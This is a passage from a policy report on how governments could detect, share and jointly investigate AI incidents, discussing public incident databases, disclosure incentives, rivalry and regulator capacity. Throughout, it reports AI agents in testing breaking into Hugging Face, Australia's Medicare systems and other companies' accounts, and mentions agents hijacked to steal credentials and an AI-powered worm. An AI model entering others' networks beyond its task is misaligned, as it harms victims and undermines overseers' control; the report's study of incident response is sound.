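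Compliance has still been uneven. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. If a country disclosed an AI incident, others might similarly block its companies' models. An AI agreement should therefore discourage penalties that go beyond what safety requires.

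### Investigating together

Civil aviation offers a model for joint investigations. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative. The purpose of the inquiry is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

For the Medicare breach, Australia would have led the investigation and the United States could have appointed a representative, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Australia would have provided the server logs and OpenAI the agent's records, so investigators might have determined whether the agent wrote one file or several.

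Access to the model would be the hardest part to negotiate. Investigators may need to rerun an agent to test their explanation of its behaviour, and a developer is likely to regard an unreleased model as one of its most valuable secrets. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR's researchers did after the Hugging Face breach, but they would need the power to set the scope of the investigation themselves.

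## Obstacles to a shared picture of AI incidents

Before governments can investigate an AI incident together, they have to know that it happened and roughly what it involved. Shared situational awareness means that several governments have the same timely and reliable picture of events. On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met at the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held in London that year, to discuss why this is difficult. They included officials, academics, campaigners and staff from frontier developers. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by the organiser, The Future Society, sets out ideas that had notable support among participants, though not everyone agreed with all of them.

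### Finding the incident

Developers hold the records of what their agents did, but they may not search them until something goes wrong elsewhere. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It found six affected runs, which made up three incidents, according to a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

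The first search can also miss victims. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that during the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents compromised four accounts at four other companies, including the New York firm Modal. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both developers later disclosed that their incidents had gone further than they first said. A government that stopped collecting information after the first notice could therefore have had an incomplete list of victims.

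OpenAI has promised more monitoring during training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls spotting unwanted behaviour in close to real time critical to preventing another such breach. A law could require this monitoring but could not guarantee that staff would interpret the alerts correctly. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.

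Contracts can also keep companies from sharing evidence about an incident. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant starts giving dangerous advice. Only the hospital has seen the advice, and only the developer knows what it changed in the model last week. The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop each side from seeing the other's data. A reporting law could override those clauses after a serious incident, but that would help only if someone had kept the data.

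### Models that anyone can download

Developers see much less of what happens with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained files and run them. The developer receives no logs from those copies and cannot switch them off. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the first evidence would probably be on the victims' computers, and the developer might learn of it from the news.

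New York has partly recognised this problem. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she issued a memo about planned amendments. The memo, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, allows a developer to describe its own limitations when it reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. Those limitations presumably include what the developer cannot see. This makes it easier to file an honest but incomplete report, but somebody else still has to supply the missing evidence.

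Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Cloud companies, for example, could report incidents involving open models that customers run on rented computers. Nobody is similarly placed to monitor a model running on a private laptop, so governments would have to rely on reports from victims, as they do for most cyberattacks. But a victim may not be able to tell that an AI model was involved.

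### What the public databases count

Until official reports are more common, governments can consult three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They differ in what they collect and how.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in studies from spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 1,478 entries | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
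| How entries arrive | The public submits reports and editors review them | The public submits reports and editors review them | AI models sort news articles |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Harm, with potential harm listed separately as hazards |
| Country | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who was harmed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severity | No | No | Yes, as judged by an AI model |

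*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the AIID and OECD totals, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives the AIAAIC total. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the first two databases' fields, which Agarwal and Nene examined in 2024.

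At that time, AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. An analyst could not combine them to find out which countries' patients AI had harmed, because AIID did not record the country and AIAAIC did not record the patients. Neither had a field for the cause. The databases also lack explicit fields for how an AI agent produced a failure, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a new registry that requires these fields.

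The databases also differ in what they count as an incident. AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI company xAI, but Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application caused it. In the OECD's monitor, the label can depend on how journalists wrote the story. An AI model classifies each article about an event, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the example of an incident that becomes a hazard because the model classifies two of its three articles as reports of potential harm.

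Using only one or two of the databases would leave out many incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged all three, removed duplicates and screened out OECD entries without actual harm. Of the remaining 9,001 incidents, 6,129 (68%) were only in the OECD's monitor.

Even the merged list has large gaps. All three databases rely mainly on English-language sources, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children. Agarwal and Nene found that, in May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of AIID's incidents, and 47% of AIAAIC's concerned the United States alone. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not widely spoken. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the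 lender eventually replaces the model. Such a case is much less likely to get an entry than one shocking answer from an American chatbot.

### Why the counts do not show how often AI fails

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm gets reported. Suppose people use a system 10 million times in one year and it causes 10 harms per million uses, or 100 in total. If the press covers 10% of them, the database gains 10 entries. The next year, use doubles, the rate of harm halves and the press covers 30%. The database then gains 30 entries, three times as many as the year before, although there are still 100 harms and each use is half as likely to cause one.

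Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries described many people. Conversely, one event can produce several entries. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The Medicare breach made news in September and again in November, so the monitor could easily count it twice.

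The trend in reported incidents is also hard to interpret. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. Much of the rise may therefore reflect growing coverage of AI. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, which would hide a real increase.

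Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking narrower questions, estimating use and harm separately, and not answering when the evidence is too weak. This is much better than comparing raw totals, but it requires figures on use that companies rarely publish. Official reports won't automatically fill the gap, because under EU law they go to different authorities and no one is required to combine or publish them. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using its common reporting framework. These submissions should add cases that journalists missed.

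### Why companies and governments keep quiet

A company that discloses an incident may face lawsuits, an investigation and lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to others who learn from its mistake. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database (AIID) has tagged public responses from the companies behind incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response.

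Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies also rarely report incidents in their filings with the US financial regulator, which must describe risks that matter to investors. They matched 1,901 incidents to these filings, and the companies themselves had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This is only indirect evidence that fear keeps companies from reporting. One misleading search result, for instance, may be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors, in which case Alphabet would not have to report it to them. The study also left out companies not registered with the regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

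Companies have become better at naming general dangers in their filings. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed, before or after the incident, fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But only about 1% of incidents led a company to add specific details to its warning. A government reading these filings would learn what companies worry about but very little about what had gone wrong.

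Athens participants suggested exempting exchanges of safety information from competition law and setting up trusted intermediaries that would remove companies' names before passing reports on. Several industries already have such intermediaries for cybersecurity. They could help developers learn from each other. But if an agent has entered a hospital's network, someone still has to send the hospital a warning that identifies it, because an anonymous summary would not show which hospital was affected.

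Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. A report that identifies a flaw and the software it affects can help criminals find unpatched systems. But complete silence is also risky. The security researcher Aonan Guan showed that attackers could hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to steal login credentials. All three companies paid rewards for the reports but issued no public warning, so people using older versions did not know they were at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

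The usual compromise is to first tell the people who can fix a flaw, and publish the details later. This gives defenders a head start, but not all of them use it. Microsoft released its patch two months before the WannaCry attack, and many organisations still hadn't installed it. An AI flaw may have no complete fix, so there may be no obvious date when the details become safe to publish. In the meantime, a government could tell others what to look for and which access to cut off, without explaining how the attack works.

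Governments also keep secrets, as the US National Security Agency did with the software flaw later used in the WannaCry attack. Military systems often have separate rules. The radio treaty lets armed forces decide how far to comply, and the EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. If a military AI agent broke into a foreign hospital by mistake, its government could send a brief warning without revealing the mission. The hospital would then have to decide whether to shut down its systems without being told how the government knew about the break-in.

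### Rivalry and shared danger

If the United States told China that an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, the warning would help the ministry, but it would also reveal that the company has a model capable of getting in. Chinese officials might conclude that the break-in was deliberate and the warning a cover story. If China discovered the intrusion first, its request for an explanation could sound like an accusation. Germany and Russia have each complained about how other governments use the UN's cyber directory.

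The radio rules offer a partial remedy because they let a government acknowledge a complaint without accepting responsibility, and an AI notice could carry the same condition. The OSCE's experience also shows that governments on bad terms can keep a contact network working. But neither remedy makes a government send a warning it would rather withhold.

The countries with the most incidents to report may also not join an international reporting system. The United States refused to sign the 2012 telecoms treaty, and neither it nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. At the Athens Roundtable, most participants wanted common practices across borders, but others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances, resources and political interests could agree on them. The Future Society recommends systems that let countries exchange information without having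 identical laws, and coalitions that include middle powers and poorer countries.

A coalition of governments could get some information without US help by requiring companies that sell AI in its member countries to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents even though the United States had no agreement to pass such reports on. A small country acting alone would have less influence over companies, and even governments with large markets could not use market access to compel reports from a foreign military or a developer that sells nothing there.

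Rivals have the strongest reason to cooperate on failures that spread across borders, as WannaCry did. An AI-powered worm could do the same, and a government that withheld a warning might find its own ministries infected. The shared interest is much weaker for a break-in like the Medicare case, which threatened one country and embarrassed a company in another. Rivals could therefore start by sharing warnings about failures that spread by themselves, and leave suspected espionage to other channels.

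### Too few experts and too many reports

A warning is of little use unless someone who receives it can assess it. The Athens participants noted that national AI safety institutes often have technical experts but cannot enforce rules, while regulators can enforce rules but lack the experts. Few countries have formal arrangements connecting the two. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. A country with no institute would first have to find someone who could understand such an email.

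The participants also thought that many organisations were not ready to carry out their response plans. Staff may never have practised the plans, may have forgotten training from long ago, or may be following instructions that newer AI systems have made obsolete. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, must hold regular exercises. The Future Society recommends similar drills for AI developers and regulators, and international funding for countries that need to build capacity. Funding can provide staff and exercises fairly quickly, but the working relationships people rely on in an emergency take years to develop.

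Even a capable office can receive more reports than it can check. The OECD states that its monitor detects an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day, although it also gives a figure of around 10. If an office received 30 reports a day and had two analysts who could each check eight a day, its backlog would grow by 14 a day and reach 70 after five working days. If the analysts checked reports in the order they arrived, an urgent report arriving then would wait more than four working days.

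Sorting reports by severity would help. The OECD's monitor already uses AI models to reduce about 1,000 AI-related news events a day to the few that matter, and governments could build similar filters for official reports. But a filter can only work from what the sender has written. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" and one small test file, so a filter might well have ranked it below a less important case described in more alarming terms. Senders should therefore have to state plainly whether an AI system entered someone else's network, and a person should read every report where the answer is yes.

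The Athens recommendations would make reports of severe incidents compulsory and leave near misses voluntary. This would limit the number of reports, but it conflicts with GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports compulsory, and the FCC's trial suggests that voluntary reports would be patchy. The Athens recommendations would also add standard AI codes to existing reporting systems. A hospital that already reports patient injuries could mark the ones involving AI, so a small health ministry would not have to run a second system. This would work only if the hospital's staff knew that AI was involved.

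### Which obstacles are easiest to remove

The table ranks the obstacles from easiest to hardest to remove. The order is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Obstacle | Main remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Common forms | Unknown levels of AI use and harms that nobody records |
| Capacity and overload | Money, training and better sorting | Shortage of experts and lack of experience |
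| Detection | Laws requiring monitoring and logs | Open models on private computers, and misjudged alerts |
| Disclosure | Law for companies, political agreement for states | Military and intelligence secrets |
| Rivalry | Political agreement | Governments that refuse to take part |

Classification comes first because governments can exchange records without agreeing on a single definition of an incident. If every record shows what happened, who was affected and whether any harm occurred, each country can apply its own definition. Building capacity costs more and takes longer, but a country can hire and train staff without a rival's consent.

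Detection is hard to address by law because a legislature can compel only those it can identify and reach. It can require a developer in its territory to keep logs and review them within two weeks, but it cannot require this of an unidentified person running a downloaded model abroad. Disclosure is harder still because the government that writes the reporting law may want exemptions for its own agencies. Rivalry between great powers is the hardest to address because no court can order one to trust another.

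The easiest obstacles to remove may not be the most damaging. Better monitoring could have allowed OpenAI to email Australia up to 54 days earlier, whereas a common form would not have made the email any earlier. Governments that host frontier developers should therefore start work on monitoring laws now, without waiting for an international form.
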